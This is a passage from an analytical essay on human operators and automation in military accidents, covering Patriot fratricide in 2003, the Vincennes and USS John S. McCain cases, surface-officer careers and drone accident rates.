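Suppose that each sortie produces one track, that the system recognises all nine missiles, and that it misclassifies a share *f* of the friendly sorties as missiles. It then produces 41,000*f* false alarms, and the chance that any given alarm is real is

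9 / (9 + 41,000*f*).

| Friendly sorties misclassified | False alarms | Real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |

A system that classifies 99.9% of friendly sorties correctly would therefore be wrong in about four out of five alarms.

These figures are only an illustration. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriots did not engage another six missiles because of where they were going to land. Counting those as real alarms raises the 18% to 27%. But counting each sortie once understates the number of chances for error. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that with about 60 Patriot units in the field, possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million sightings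 would produce 100 false alarms, although repeated sightings of the same aircraft are not independent.

Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The match with the last row of the table is a coincidence, because alarms do not always lead to launches, and crews saw other false tracks without firing. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, television reporter Robert Riggs was in a command post when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

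Drills can mislead a crew about how often alarms are real. If each exercise had ten missiles and ten friendly aircraft, a system that misclassified one friendly aircraft in 1,000 would raise a false alarm about once in every 100 exercises. Trainees would learn, correctly for the exercise, that an alarm means a missile and that the best response is to fire quickly. In Iraq, with the same software and error rate, most alarms would have been false. Training needs simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, which the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, noted in 2005 were required for testing a Patriot battalion.

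A crew that knew these odds would still have needed a way to tell real alarms from false ones. If it ignored alarms because most were false, it could have let through a missile with a chemical warhead. If an independent check rejected 90% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the 41 false alarms in the last row would fall to about four, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 18% to 69%. In 2003, such checks were often missing. The Defense Science Board found that the secure IFF mode "performed very poorly" and that a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own headquarters.

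### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had warned the Army in a 1992 paper against relying on Patriot's automatic mode.

Hawley argues that alertness was only part of the problem. Training concentrated on certifying soldiers to join a crew, and the Army's own board of inquiry criticised its "rote drills". Hawley thinks such training makes people brittle in the same way as software, able to handle cases they have practised but not ambiguous ones. Soldiers also moved to other jobs before they became proficient. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army cut training and used less experienced crews, while teaching them to trust the system without question.

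Hawley argues that a more automated machine needs more expert operators, contrary to what the Army had assumed. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the cases it cannot handle, while giving them less practice at handling anything. To supervise it well, operators need to know how the software classifies targets, and they need long experience with difficult cases to learn when to doubt it. This requires specialists who stay in the job. Hawley names nuclear submarines among the organisations that manage such risks well, and says that Patriot units are not among them.

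Hawley's diagnosis fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. A tactical director who had worked with Patriot for years would probably have known what readying a launcher would do. It is less clear what a more expert crew could have learned about the Tornado in one minute, with its IFF broken. Hawley also does not compare experienced and inexperienced crews using the same software. His conclusion is more pessimistic than a call for experts, because he considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system to be, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". He would still keep automatic mode, because people approving each shot could not keep up with a large missile attack.

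### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This took the decision away from the battery crew, but a ballistic missile can arrive before permission is given. No further missiles came during the campaign. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

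The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed changes that included satellite radios to connect battalions with higher headquarters and software that better classified objects and matched tracks. The Army also added people to oversee firing decisions. Instructors introduced cases like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong.

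However, the Army did not make training much longer. It mostly added material to the old courses, and operators still moved on before they became fully proficient. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during later tests of software upgrades, particularly when crews faced new situations outside the script. He does not say which tests or how many incidents. The Army runs such tests over long periods; one lasted from May 2012 to January 2013, according to DOT&E. Without counts from before and after the reforms, it is unclear whether the incidents became rarer.

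### The Navy's approach to Aegis

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy used similar machines in opposite ways. The Army's guidance and drills favoured the system's decision, while the Navy favoured the sailor's. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify an Aegis track, and they can do so manually even when the system is running automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and described combat training as "never-ending".

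Distrust of the equipment doesn't necessarily make a crew slower to shoot. The same manual advised having other aircraft inspect a contact that gave no IFF reply, but if time was short, sailors had to assume it was an enemy. Such a rule would not have protected the Tornado, whose IFF had failed.

Agreement among several people is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because they may all be repeating one report. Three other members of the *Vincennes* crew agreed that the airliner was descending, but investigators could not establish that they had concluded this independently. Many of the crew were listening to the same voice circuits.

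Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach rules out accidents. The comparison can't support a stronger conclusion, because it rests on one Navy shootdown and two by the Army 15 years later, in a different war. The manual was also written after *Vincennes*, so it may show what the Navy learned from the disaster rather than how it had trained that crew.

### Ding's alternative: the accident begins in design

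In *Machine Failing*, political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that the main cause of operators' failures lies much earlier, in the way the US military buys software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials write detailed requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future operators mostly test it at the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

Ding expects this to cause accidents in three ways. Displays become hard to use. Developers fail to foresee how crews will operate the system. The military may field the system even after testers find a fault.

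His best evidence on *Vincennes* comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis for the contractor RCA in the mid-1970s. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier systems and wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He argued with a superior about it and lost, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper during combat. According to Jaffe, the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting that lasted a few hours.

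Ding also discusses a theory that a reused track number misled the crew. The airliner began as track 4474 and became 4131 when Aegis matched its data with those from *Sides*. The computer then gave the old number to a distant US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have heard about an aircraft that really was descending. Fogarty ruled out a related kind of track mix-up, but the timeline in the Department of Defense report gives this theory some support. About two minutes before the missiles hit, a console operator briefly selected 4474, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was really about 380. The similar speeds might be a coincidence, and the coordinator may have read the shrinking distance as altitude. A display with a clear climb indicator would have made either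 mistake easier to catch.

The evidence on Patriot is similar. The military already knew from exercises that Patriot's IFF worked badly. Operational tests had also shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the problem or covered it in operators' training. In 1991, a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran had left a Patriot unable to stop a Scud, which killed 28 soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

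Ding thinks that more experienced crews could have done little to reduce the risk of the Patriot shootdowns, because the crews had so little time and information. This is where he and Hawley disagree most. They agree about the acquisition process, which both criticise for letting users test a system only when it is nearly finished. Ding relies on Hawley's work for much of his evidence.

The main weakness in Ding's argument is his choice of cases. Three are accidents with software developed by the waterfall method: those involving Aegis and Patriot, and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. But Aegis and Patriot have operated for decades, usually without shooting down the wrong aircraft, so the method of development cannot by itself explain why they failed on particular days. Ding's one success is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that worked closely with users. During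 the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, it repaired an overloaded flight-planning program within 12 hours. This shows the value of quick feedback, but a Patriot crew does not have hours to recover from a fault.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Ding writes that his theory would gain strong support from an accident that met three conditions: a known flaw in development caused it, the flaw had not made the system more complex, and better training could not have overcome the flaw. His cases do not clearly meet the last condition. The Army could have warned crews that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and it could have told the battery at Dhahran how often to restart its computer. The crew of *Vincennes* could have read the correct altitude from the existing display.

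Comparing Patriot's record before and after 2003 will not settle the matter either, because the Army changed the software, the training and the firing rules at the same time. An experiment could vary them separately. Experienced and inexperienced crews would face the same simulated air traffic, with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft and a few unfamiliar faults. Half of each group would use the existing displays, and the other half displays that operators had helped to design. If experience greatly reduced wrong shots on the old displays, that would support Hawley's call for expertise. If experienced crews did little better than novices until the displays changed, Ding would have the stronger case. Because a crew could avoid hitting friendly aircraft by never firing, the experimenters would also have to count the enemy missiles that each crew let through.

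Patriot's foreign users offer another comparison. Eighteen countries operate the system, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. If some keep their operators in the job longer, their exercise results could show what experience adds when the software is much the same. The 2003 war is too small a sample for this comparison. American units made up about 40 of the 62 Patriot units there and were responsible for both mistaken shootdowns, but if every unit had been equally likely to make each mistake, the chance of both being American would still have been about 42%.

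## Generalist officers and computerised ship controls, 2003 to today

Steering a ship is simpler than air defence, where a crew has to judge an object it cannot see. But in August 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* lost track of which console controlled the rudder, and ten sailors died in the collision that followed. The officers in charge were generalists, and the Navy had installed a computerised steering system without making sure anyone on the bridge could operate it in an emergency.

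### A career in several departments

Surface warfare officers run the US Navy's surface ships, and their generalist career goes back to the 1899 merger of engineers and deck officers. Watts describes the usual pattern in *The Commanding Officer Must Be a Fighting Engineer*. New officers typically serve in two departments during their first two tours, often engineering and then another, such as weapons or navigation. Later they head departments of the same or different kinds. Before they can command a ship, they must qualify in three watch posts: running the bridge, directing the ship's weapons and supervising the engineering plant.

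Many careers are less varied than this. The vast majority of officers head the same kind of department twice, according to the Navy's reply in *Navy Readiness* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). But this does not guarantee practice at sea. One officer told GAO that an officer could qualify to drive a ship as an ensign, the most junior officer rank, "and never do so again in your career".

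### Training on discs

In 2003 the Navy closed its classroom course for new surface officers and gave them compact discs to study aboard their first ships. Fierro, a retired captain who taught at the surface warfare school, describes the change in *The Surface Warfare Officer Career Path* as a way to save money. Fierro also reports that people close to the decision said it rested largely on anecdotes from junior officers who knew the decision-makers.

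Navy officials still defend having officers earn their ship-driving qualification aboard ship during their first tour, because it costs less and they train on the equipment they will use. But this works only if the ship goes to sea and somebody aboard has time to teach. Officers told GAO that other duties, long maintenance periods and competition for time on the bridge interfered with their training. To make up for later resignations, the Navy commissions nearly twice as many surface officers as it has junior posts for, and a destroyer may carry up to twenty first-tour officers.

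The Navy has since restored classroom training. An officer surveyed in 2020 said the course lasted eight weeks and thought it was still too short. The discs probably weakened the training of a generation of officers, but they did not directly cause the *McCain* collision. The Navy announced the contract for the ship's new bridge system in 2008, so the old course could not have covered it.

### Less than four minutes

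Before dawn on 21 August 2017, *McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in a busy shipping lane near Singapore. On the destroyer's bridge, sailors could control the rudder and engines by touch screen from either of two neighbouring stations, the helm and the lee helm. About an hour earlier the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had switched the system to a backup manual mode.

At 5:19 Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time. Naval Safety Command's *This Day in Naval Safety History* explains that the helmsman was holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder to counter the current. Sanchez ordered the lee helmsman to take over the throttles. While making the change, the sailors accidentally transferred the steering to the lee helm as well. *Professional Mariner* puts the transfer at 5:20:39.

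The helmsman could no longer move the rudder and concluded that the steering had failed. The steering was working normally, but the other station controlled it. Nobody there was applying the right rudder that the current required, so the ship began to turn left towards the tanker.

The bridge then ordered the ship to slow down. The throttles for the two propellers normally moved together, but the sailors had unknowingly unlinked them during the transfer. The lee helmsman therefore slowed only the left propeller, and the faster right one pushed the ship further into its left turn. Sailors at a separate set of steering controls in the stern also briefly turned the rudder left by mistake. The ships collided at 5:24. Besides the ten deaths, 48 of the destroyer's sailors were injured.

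The console had an emergency button that would have restored control of the steering. In findings reproduced by PassageMaker, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crew would probably have avoided the collision by pressing it.

### Bad design or missing knowledge?

The U.S. Navy concluded that nobody on the bridge watch team, including the captain and the executive officer, was properly trained to operate the console during a steering failure. The NTSB found that training did not ensure the crew could perform even basic tasks, such as transferring control between stations.

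Some of these sailors had nevertheless qualified on paper. Soule writes that the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch, a senior sailor on the bridge, were on loan from the cruiser USS *Antietam*. Sanchez signed the boatswain's mate's qualification on the day of arrival, although the sailor had never used *McCain*'s bridge equipment at sea. Naval Reactors sends its own inspectors to check what operators know, but on *McCain* the people certifying others did not fully understand the console themselves.

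Poor design and missing knowledge both contributed to the main errors:

| Error | How the design contributed | What the crew needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Steering moved to the lee helm | In backup mode, one station could take control without any action at the other | How to transfer control, which the ship's written procedures did not explain |
| The crew believed the steering had failed | The display was crowded and hard to interpret | That the emergency button would restore control |
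| Only one propeller slowed down | Touch screens gave less physical feedback than mechanical throttles | How to check whether the throttles were linked |

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the use of backup mode as a contributing factor and finds that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. In *Machine Failing*, Ding instead traces the accident to designers who automated the bridge without consulting the Navy's own experts on how people use machines. Crews had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident.

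The emergency button is good evidence for the NTSB's view, since one piece of knowledge would probably have saved the ship despite its poor design. But Ding's argument better explains how the crew got into trouble. Sanchez had come to rely on backup mode, which removed the safeguard against accidental transfers, partly because some of the system's automated functions had been hard to understand during sea trials. Avoiding automation for this reason resembles algorithm aversion, although the system was not giving advice. Investigators also found the system's technical documentation poor, so even a good instructor would have had little material to teach from.

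Neither explanation covers everything. The watch team was severely short of sleep. Sanchez had ignored senior officers' advice to post a larger watch team in good time, and then rearranged the controls while the ship was close to others. The crew also never radioed nearby ships about the problem, although the captain's standing orders required it.

The collision is stronger evidence against letting people operate a system they have not learned than against generalist careers. A career navigator would not have known about the emergency button without being taught, and the sailors at the controls were not officers. The crew could have learned what they needed without spending a career on it. The private pilots in the Illinois experiment learned a comparable emergency routine in about four lessons.

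### New training and old throttles

The *McCain* collision was one of four serious Navy accidents at sea in 2017. Seven sailors had died in a collision aboard another destroyer, USS *Fitzgerald*, two months earlier. The Navy planned to triple the hours of ship-driving training by 2021. It lengthened officers' first tours and required them to spend their second tour in a ship's crew rather than on a staff. Since 2018, officers have kept a logbook of their time on the bridge, and they must pass ship-driving assessments at several points in their careers. They practise in simulators that look and handle like their next ship.

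The Navy also surveyed its crews about the bridge system, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 it announced that it would start putting physical throttles back into destroyers in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. It also planned simpler touch screens. Ding points out there was no evidence that the Navy would involve crews in the redesign.

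It is hard to tell how well these changes have worked. GAO found in 2019 that the Navy had no plan to evaluate the new training comprehensively. By October 2024 the Navy had collected more than 3,200 sets of data to study whether new officers were getting enough practice, but GAO had received no results by that December. *SWO Specialization* (2026), published by the Center for International Maritime Security, credits the Navy with reforming ship handling quickly but points to continuing near misses and the grounding of the destroyer USS *Howard* in 2023. A few accidents are not enough to show whether the overall rate has risen or fallen.

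### How other navies divide the work

GAO compared the American career with those in five foreign navies, and none of them kept its officers generalists throughout:

| Navy | Career | Can engineers command ships? | When officers qualify to drive a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Generalist throughout | Yes, there is no separate engineering career | During the first tour |
| Britain | Separate deck and engineering careers | No | After a dedicated training tour |
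| Italy | Separate deck and engineering careers | No | Partly before the first tour, fully during it |
| France | Separate deck and engineering careers | Yes, if they volunteer | Before the first tour |
| Japan | Generalist, then specialised by department | Yes, but few do | Partly before the first tour, fully during an early one |
| South Korea | Generalist, then specialised by type of ship | Yes, there is no separate engineering career | During the first tour |

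Britain and Italy give future captains some engineering instruction in place of a tour in the engine room. Both have had trouble keeping engineers, who have fewer opportunities for promotion and can find good civilian jobs. Britain has improved retention by reserving senior posts for engineers and paying them a bonus. In France, where engineers can seek command, 90% of surface officers stay beyond their compulsory service, though French officials do not attribute this to the career structure alone.

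GAO's review shows that large navies can work with specialists, but it compared careers, training and retention rather than accident rates, so it doesn't show that those navies' ships are safer. The British and French practice of certifying officers before their first regular tour might matter as much as specialisation, and the US Navy could adopt it while keeping its generalists.

### What surface officers want

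In 2020 GAO surveyed a random sample of American surface officers, from ensigns to captains. It estimated that 65% thought specialised careers would best prepare them for their duties, while 16% preferred the generalist career. The navy's stated aim is to produce commanding officers, but only 22% of officers who had not yet commanded a ship were sure they wanted to. Asked about their own careers, 37% preferred a specialism that did not lead to command, 30% preferred one that did, and 18% preferred the existing path.

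Only 351 of the 852 officers surveyed replied, but GAO adjusted for differences in who answered, and the gap between 65% and 16% is far too large for sampling error to explain. A more serious limitation is that preferences are not evidence of competence. Fierro warns against giving junior officers' opinions too much weight, and the decision to close the classroom course shows the danger. However, GAO's survey was much more systematic than those anecdotes and included senior officers.

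Specialisation might persuade more officers to stay. Of the junior officers surveyed, 45% said they were not at all likely to continue in a generalist career, compared with 13% for a specialised one without command. But actual retention gives less reason for confidence. After eight years, 38% of surface officers remained in their community, the same share as submariners, who specialise by department in mid-career. The share was 64% for aviators, but pilots owe eight years of service after flight training.

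### The case for generalists

The head of the surface force told GAO that captains must know how to drive, fight and lead their ships, and that specialists would be less prepared for this. If an engine fails during an attack, for example, the captain has to decide whether to keep fighting, withdraw or shut down equipment for repair, and must weigh advice from several departments that each know only part of the problem. Fierro argues that a British captain with little engineering experience depends completely on the chief engineer.

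The *McCain* collision gives this argument some support, because the bridge team had to make sense of the steering, the engines and the surrounding traffic at once. But the captain's varied career had not prepared him for that. The record of British submarines suggests that a captain can safely rely on an expert engineer. A captain needs to know enough to question specialists and recognise when their advice conflicts, but does not need to be able to do their jobs.

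Fierro's practical objections are stronger. Engineers in the British system do not stand the watch that directs the ship's weapons, so an American destroyer using that system would need at least one more senior officer to share the watch. The Navy has more than 80 cruisers and destroyers, so it would need roughly 80 extra officers at sea. Separate careers would also remove engineers from the competition for command, where Fierro says they do unusually well. They may do well because engineering tours produce good captains, or because the Navy gives those demanding tours to its best officers.

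Roncolato, another defender of generalists, argues in CIMSEC's *Specialization vs. Warfighting* that each step towards specialisation creates pressure for the next and leaves commanders less time to think about war, much as Mahan feared in the age of steam. Rielage objects more narrowly in CIMSEC's *No Time to Specialize* that the Navy could have absorbed the disruption of specialising in 2020, but cannot now that a conflict with China might be close.

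James Holmes of the Naval War College, writing in 19FortyFive, recommends a compromise in which officers learn something about everything and master one thing. Ernest King's 1919 plan had a similar aim.

### A decision still pending

The Navy accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations but defended its existing system. It said it had already studied alternatives, though it could not give GAO any documents from those studies. It also described a 2004 experiment in which new officers concentrated on ship handling and navigation instead of leading sailors. The Navy dropped the idea after only 15% of junior officers said they were excited about it and 89% said it would cut important leadership training. Those figures don't measure whether the officers became better ship drivers.

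In 2022 a Navy task force studied how to move from generalists to specialists, and the following year the Navy told GAO that it was considering a pilot programme. GAO had heard nothing more by December 2024. In 2026 Watts still described the generalist career as the norm. The U.S. Navy's *Surface Warfare Officer Community Brief* (31 August 2026) lists specialised jobs for junior officers, including advanced engineering instructor and commander of an unmanned-systems division.

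The Navy is also reconsidering who should command its amphibious ships, some of which have had aviators as captains. In April 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, signed a memo proposing that only surface warfare officers command these ships, but MyBaseGuide reports that the Navy had no formal plan for the change.

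## Drone operators, 1990s to 2026

Drones have come closer than ships to providing a controlled test of whether specialists or generalists have fewer accidents, since no navy has compared the two kinds of crew on identical ships. In the 2000s the US Air Force and the US Army flew drones in the same wars. The Air Force used officers who had already qualified in crewed aircraft, while the Army trained enlisted soldiers who might never have flown anything. Some of the Army's drones could also land themselves, and the two services' drones differed in so many other ways that their accident records cannot show which kind of pilot was safer.

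### Officers and sergeants

The Air Force's policy dates from the mid-1990s. Rafnson (2010), in *Enlisted or Officer Drone Pilots?*, writes that General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff, assigned instructor pilots to the service's first drones after seeing the Army's problems with its own. In Afghanistan, a crew near the runway handled take-off and landing over a local radio link, and pilots in Nevada flew the rest of the mission by satellite.

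The U.S. Army treated drone flying as a technical trade. Its *15W UAS operators learn ground, flight skills on FH* describes a 21-week course that trained 864 enlisted students a year to plan missions and to launch, fly and recover drones. These operators served in the war zone alongside the troops who needed the drones' video.

The argument was partly about status, as it had been with the flying sergeants of the 1940s. In The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual*, an Army sergeant who had operated drones in Iraq called training in crewed aircraft "irrelevant" to the job and resented comparisons to a video game.

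### What the accident rates count

Early drones crashed often. According to Pentagon totals from the early 2000s, the Air Force's Predator had 32 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours, the Army's Hunter had 55, and the Pioneer, which the Navy and Marine Corps used, had 334. The Congressional Research Service (2003) told Congress that drones had 100 times the accident rate of manned aircraft. That ratio fits the Pioneer but is too high for the Predator. A Pentagon reliability study, reported by Norris, put the Predator's rate at 34 and the F-16 fighter's at 3.35, a ratio of about ten.

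Later figures are lower, but they are not all measures of the same thing. The table adds rates from Jaussi and Hoffmann's *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (2018), AVweb's *Accident Rates*, and Stanley's Air Force article *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*.

| Period | Aircraft | Rate per 100,000 flight hours | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
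| To the early 2000s | Pioneer | 334 | Major accidents |
| To the early 2000s | Hunter | 55 | Major accidents |
| To the early 2000s | Predator | 32 | Major accidents |
| Five years to fiscal 2005 | Predator | 14.2 | Aircraft lost |
| 2009 | Predator | 7.5 | Accidents |
| About 2014 | Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk together | 3.23 | Aircraft lost |
| About 2014 | Reaper | 1.93 | Accidents |

The services call an accident Class A, or major, if it destroys the aircraft, kills or permanently disables someone, or causes damage above a set cost. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement*, that cost rose from $1 million to $2 million in fiscal 2010. Some accidents that would previously have counted as Class A therefore no longer did.

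Air Force drones clearly became safer, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from their pilots. Jaussi and Hoffmann point out that an aircraft's accident rate usually falls as the fleet flies more hours and its users fix early faults. At the start of the five years to fiscal 2005, the Predator had flown only 17,476 hours in total. The A-10 attack aircraft, which had a loss rate of 1.6 in the same period, had already flown nearly 3.8 million. The Air Force Safety Center credits both better pilot training and changes to the Predator's design, but does not separate their effects.

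Comparisons with civilian flying are even less reliable. Stanley reports that the Air Force's drones were safer than private and other non-commercial aircraft, which had more than 12 accidents per 100,000 hours. But the drone figure counted only lost aircraft, while civilian accidents can include those in which an aircraft is substantially damaged but flies again.

### Young's complaint

On 27 April 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing chief weapons buyer, told reporters that the Air Force had lost a third of all the Predators it had bought. He blamed a significant share of the losses on the ground control station or the pilot, and complained that the Air Force had not budgeted for automatic landing. By contrast, he said, the Army's drones could land themselves, and it had lost "an insignificant fraction" of them (Stars and Stripes, *Official*).

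The Register presented this as a victory for automation and "cheaply-trained operators" over qualified pilots. The phrase was the newspaper's own. Young complained mainly about the missing equipment.

Young's spokesman soon sent an e-mail, quoted in *Young Slams AF Over UAV Dough* (2009), correcting some of the numbers. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994, rather than 183, and had lost 65 of them in Class A accidents. Human error accounted for 36% of these accidents, and about 15% of the losses happened during landing.

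Fifteen per cent of 65 is about ten aircraft, or 5% of all the Predators the Air Force had bought. Defense Daily quoted Young as estimating that automatic landing could have prevented "probably a sixth" of the losses. The Pentagon's larger estimate, a 25% reduction in the accident rate, also assumed improvements to the ground stations. The share of a fleet that crashes is a poor measure of safety, because aircraft that fly more have more chances to crash.

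The spokesman acknowledged that Young's office had no similar crash data for the Army's Shadow, the other half of the comparison. Figures that Rafnson later read from a graph in a Pentagon planning document suggest that the Shadow's early record was poor, with 375 accidents of the two most serious classes per 100,000 hours. Young may still have been right that Shadows rarely crashed on landing.

### The Air Force's defence

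Air & Space Forces Magazine replied that the Pentagon itself had told the Air Force to get as many drones as possible over Iraq and Afghanistan, where the service was keeping 35 patrols in the air at once. No automatic landing system was available for the Predator, and the one on the larger Global Hawk was too heavy for it. The Air Force had instead reduced landing accidents by moving crews close to the runways, because commands sent from the United States reached the aircraft after a delay. An Air Force officer added in *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses* (Malenic) that the service would eventually install automatic landing on its large drones.

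Rafnson, an Air Force major, argued that the service needed officers to fly its drones because its missions were harder than the Army's. A Predator's camera could swing out of control if the aircraft flew directly over a target, and a steep bank could block the satellite signal. The pilot had to keep one wing low, but not too low, to hold the target in view, and idle the engine so that people below would not hear it. The aircraft lost height as it did this, so the pilot also had to coordinate with other aircraft nearby. Army drones usually flew lower, in airspace set aside for their own units.

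This is a good argument for skilled pilots but a weaker one for making them officers, since an enlisted pilot could learn the same manoeuvre. It also supports Jeffrey Ding's argument that operators often have to make up for design problems, because the pilot needed this skill partly due to where engineers had put the camera and the antenna.

Rafnson also claimed that Army drones crashed 3.6 times as often as the Air Force's, and thought this reflected the better qualifications of Air Force pilots. The calculation used these rates, each for serious accidents after an aircraft type had flown 10,000 hours:

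| Army drone | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Air Force drone | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 375 | Reaper | 47 |
| Hunter | 95 | Global Hawk | 46 |
| I-Gnat-ER | 26 | Predator | 45 |
| **Sum** | **496** | **Sum** | **138** |

Adding the rates of different aircraft makes no sense, so the ratio of 3.6 (496 divided by 138) is not a valid comparison. Buying a fourth type of drone would have raised the Army's sum even if that drone was very safe. A proper comparison would divide each service's total accidents by its total flight hours.

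The fairest comparison in the table, between the I-Gnat-ER and the Predator, suggests the opposite. The two aircraft had almost the same wingspan, but the I-Gnat-ER had a lower accident rate, 26 compared with 45. However, if these rates cover only the first 10,000 hours, the I-Gnat-ER had two or three accidents and the Predator four or five, so the difference could easily be chance.

Among Air Force drones, the Global Hawk landed automatically and the Predator did not, yet their accident rates were almost identical. This suggests that automatic landing does not greatly improve a drone's overall safety, but the evidence is weak because the two aircraft differed greatly in size and there were again very few accidents.

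### How automatic landing replaces a skill

Landing a Predator by hand was difficult. Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded the Air Force wing at Kandahar in Afghanistan, told the trade publication GCN that the pilot typed commands on a keyboard and saw the runway as if "through a soda straw". By the end of a mission the aircraft had burned most of its fuel and was so light that a strong crosswind could toss it about.

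The Shadow drone used an automatic landing system, so its operator no longer needed a pilot's manual skill to land. A radar beside the runway tracked a transponder on the aircraft and measured its direction and height. Software compared that position with the correct path down to the runway and sent commands to change the drone's speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushed the aircraft too far off the path, the system flew it around for another attempt. An executive at the Shadow's manufacturer, which had an interest in promoting the system, told GCN that it had handled more than 100,000 missions and caused very few landing accidents.

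Automatic landing removed the need for one skill, but operators still needed others. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021), an Army review of recent accidents, describes a crew that failed to load terrain data into the control station, after which the drone flew into the ground. Another crew ignored an ice warning and did not turn on the de-icing. A third entered the wrong settings for a lost radio link and failed to point an antenna at the ground station, and the drone ran out of fuel. These errors had little to do with steering. Like the crew of the Model 299 bomber in 1935, the operators missed steps before or during the flight, and at least one of those steps was on the checklist.

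Koch also reports that equipment failures still caused most Army drone accidents in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, but that human error caused 40% of the Shadow's accidents, up from 17% in the previous three years. The rate of less serious accidents (roughly $50,000 to $2 million in damage) nearly doubled as the fleet's annual flying fell from 77,286 hours in fiscal 2017 to about 30,700 in 2021. If the rate doubled between the two three-year periods, accidents from human error became about 4.7 times as frequent per hour flown (2 × 40/17).

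Operators who fly less may lose skill, but Koch gives no figures for individual operators to test this. The Army's larger Gray Eagle does not show the same pattern. It flew 30% fewer hours in fiscal 2021, but its accident rate did not change noticeably. Human error still caused about 41% of its accidents. Koch puts much of the blame on supervisors who failed to enforce training standards and the use of checklists.

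### Why the records do not settle the argument

At least five differences between the services could explain a difference in their accident rates, besides who was flying:

- **Airframe.** A Shadow weighed about 170 kg and a Predator about 1,020 kg. The Army's nearest equivalent to the Predator, then called the Sky Warrior and later the Gray Eagle, was not yet fully ready for combat when Young spoke.
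- **Automation.** The Shadow had both enlisted operators and automatic landing. A low rate of landing accidents therefore cannot show whether short training would have been enough without the automation.
- **Mission.** Air Force drones generally flew higher and farther, carried more weapons and relied on satellite links.
- **Maintenance.** Many accidents began with a failed part. A comparison of pilots would have to remove these accidents or show that both services maintained their drones equally well.
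- **Reporting.** The services used different accident classes for different drones, and analysts did not agree on what counted as human error. Jaussi and Hoffmann list studies that found human factors in anything from 42% to 79% of accidents involving mostly Predators and Reapers, while Young's office gave 36% for the Predator.

Neither service ran an experiment that had officers and enlisted operators fly the same drones on the same missions, with and without automatic landing, though such a comparison would have been useful. The evidence supports automating landings more strongly than it supports either service's choice of pilots, since landing causes many accidents and a machine can take it over even if the operator remains highly trained.

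### Drone-only pilots and missing training

The Air Force gradually dropped its original requirement that drone pilots first fly other military aircraft. In September 2009 it graduated a trial group of drone pilots who had not done so, and it then created a permanent career for officers who would fly only drones. In 2015 it decided to train enlisted pilots for the unarmed Global Hawk, while officers continued to fly the armed Predator and Reaper.

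Accident rates kept falling as drone-only pilots joined the force. This is some evidence that drone pilots did not need experience in crewed aircraft, but the Air Force was also replacing the Predator with the Reaper, which had more backup systems. Cockpit experience also may not transfer completely to flying drones. Jaussi and Hoffmann cite a Reaper accident that showed how hard it can be to recognise a stall, in which the wings lose lift, from a control room on the ground.

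The Air Force and the Army both had trouble completing the training they already required. GAO reported in 2015 that, in seven Air Force drone units, an average of only 35% of pilots had completed the training for all their required missions. The Army was short of experienced instructors and had waived entry requirements for about 40% of the operators taking its instructor course. Comparing official syllabuses would therefore overstate how much preparation pilots in either service received.

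### Ukraine's drone branch

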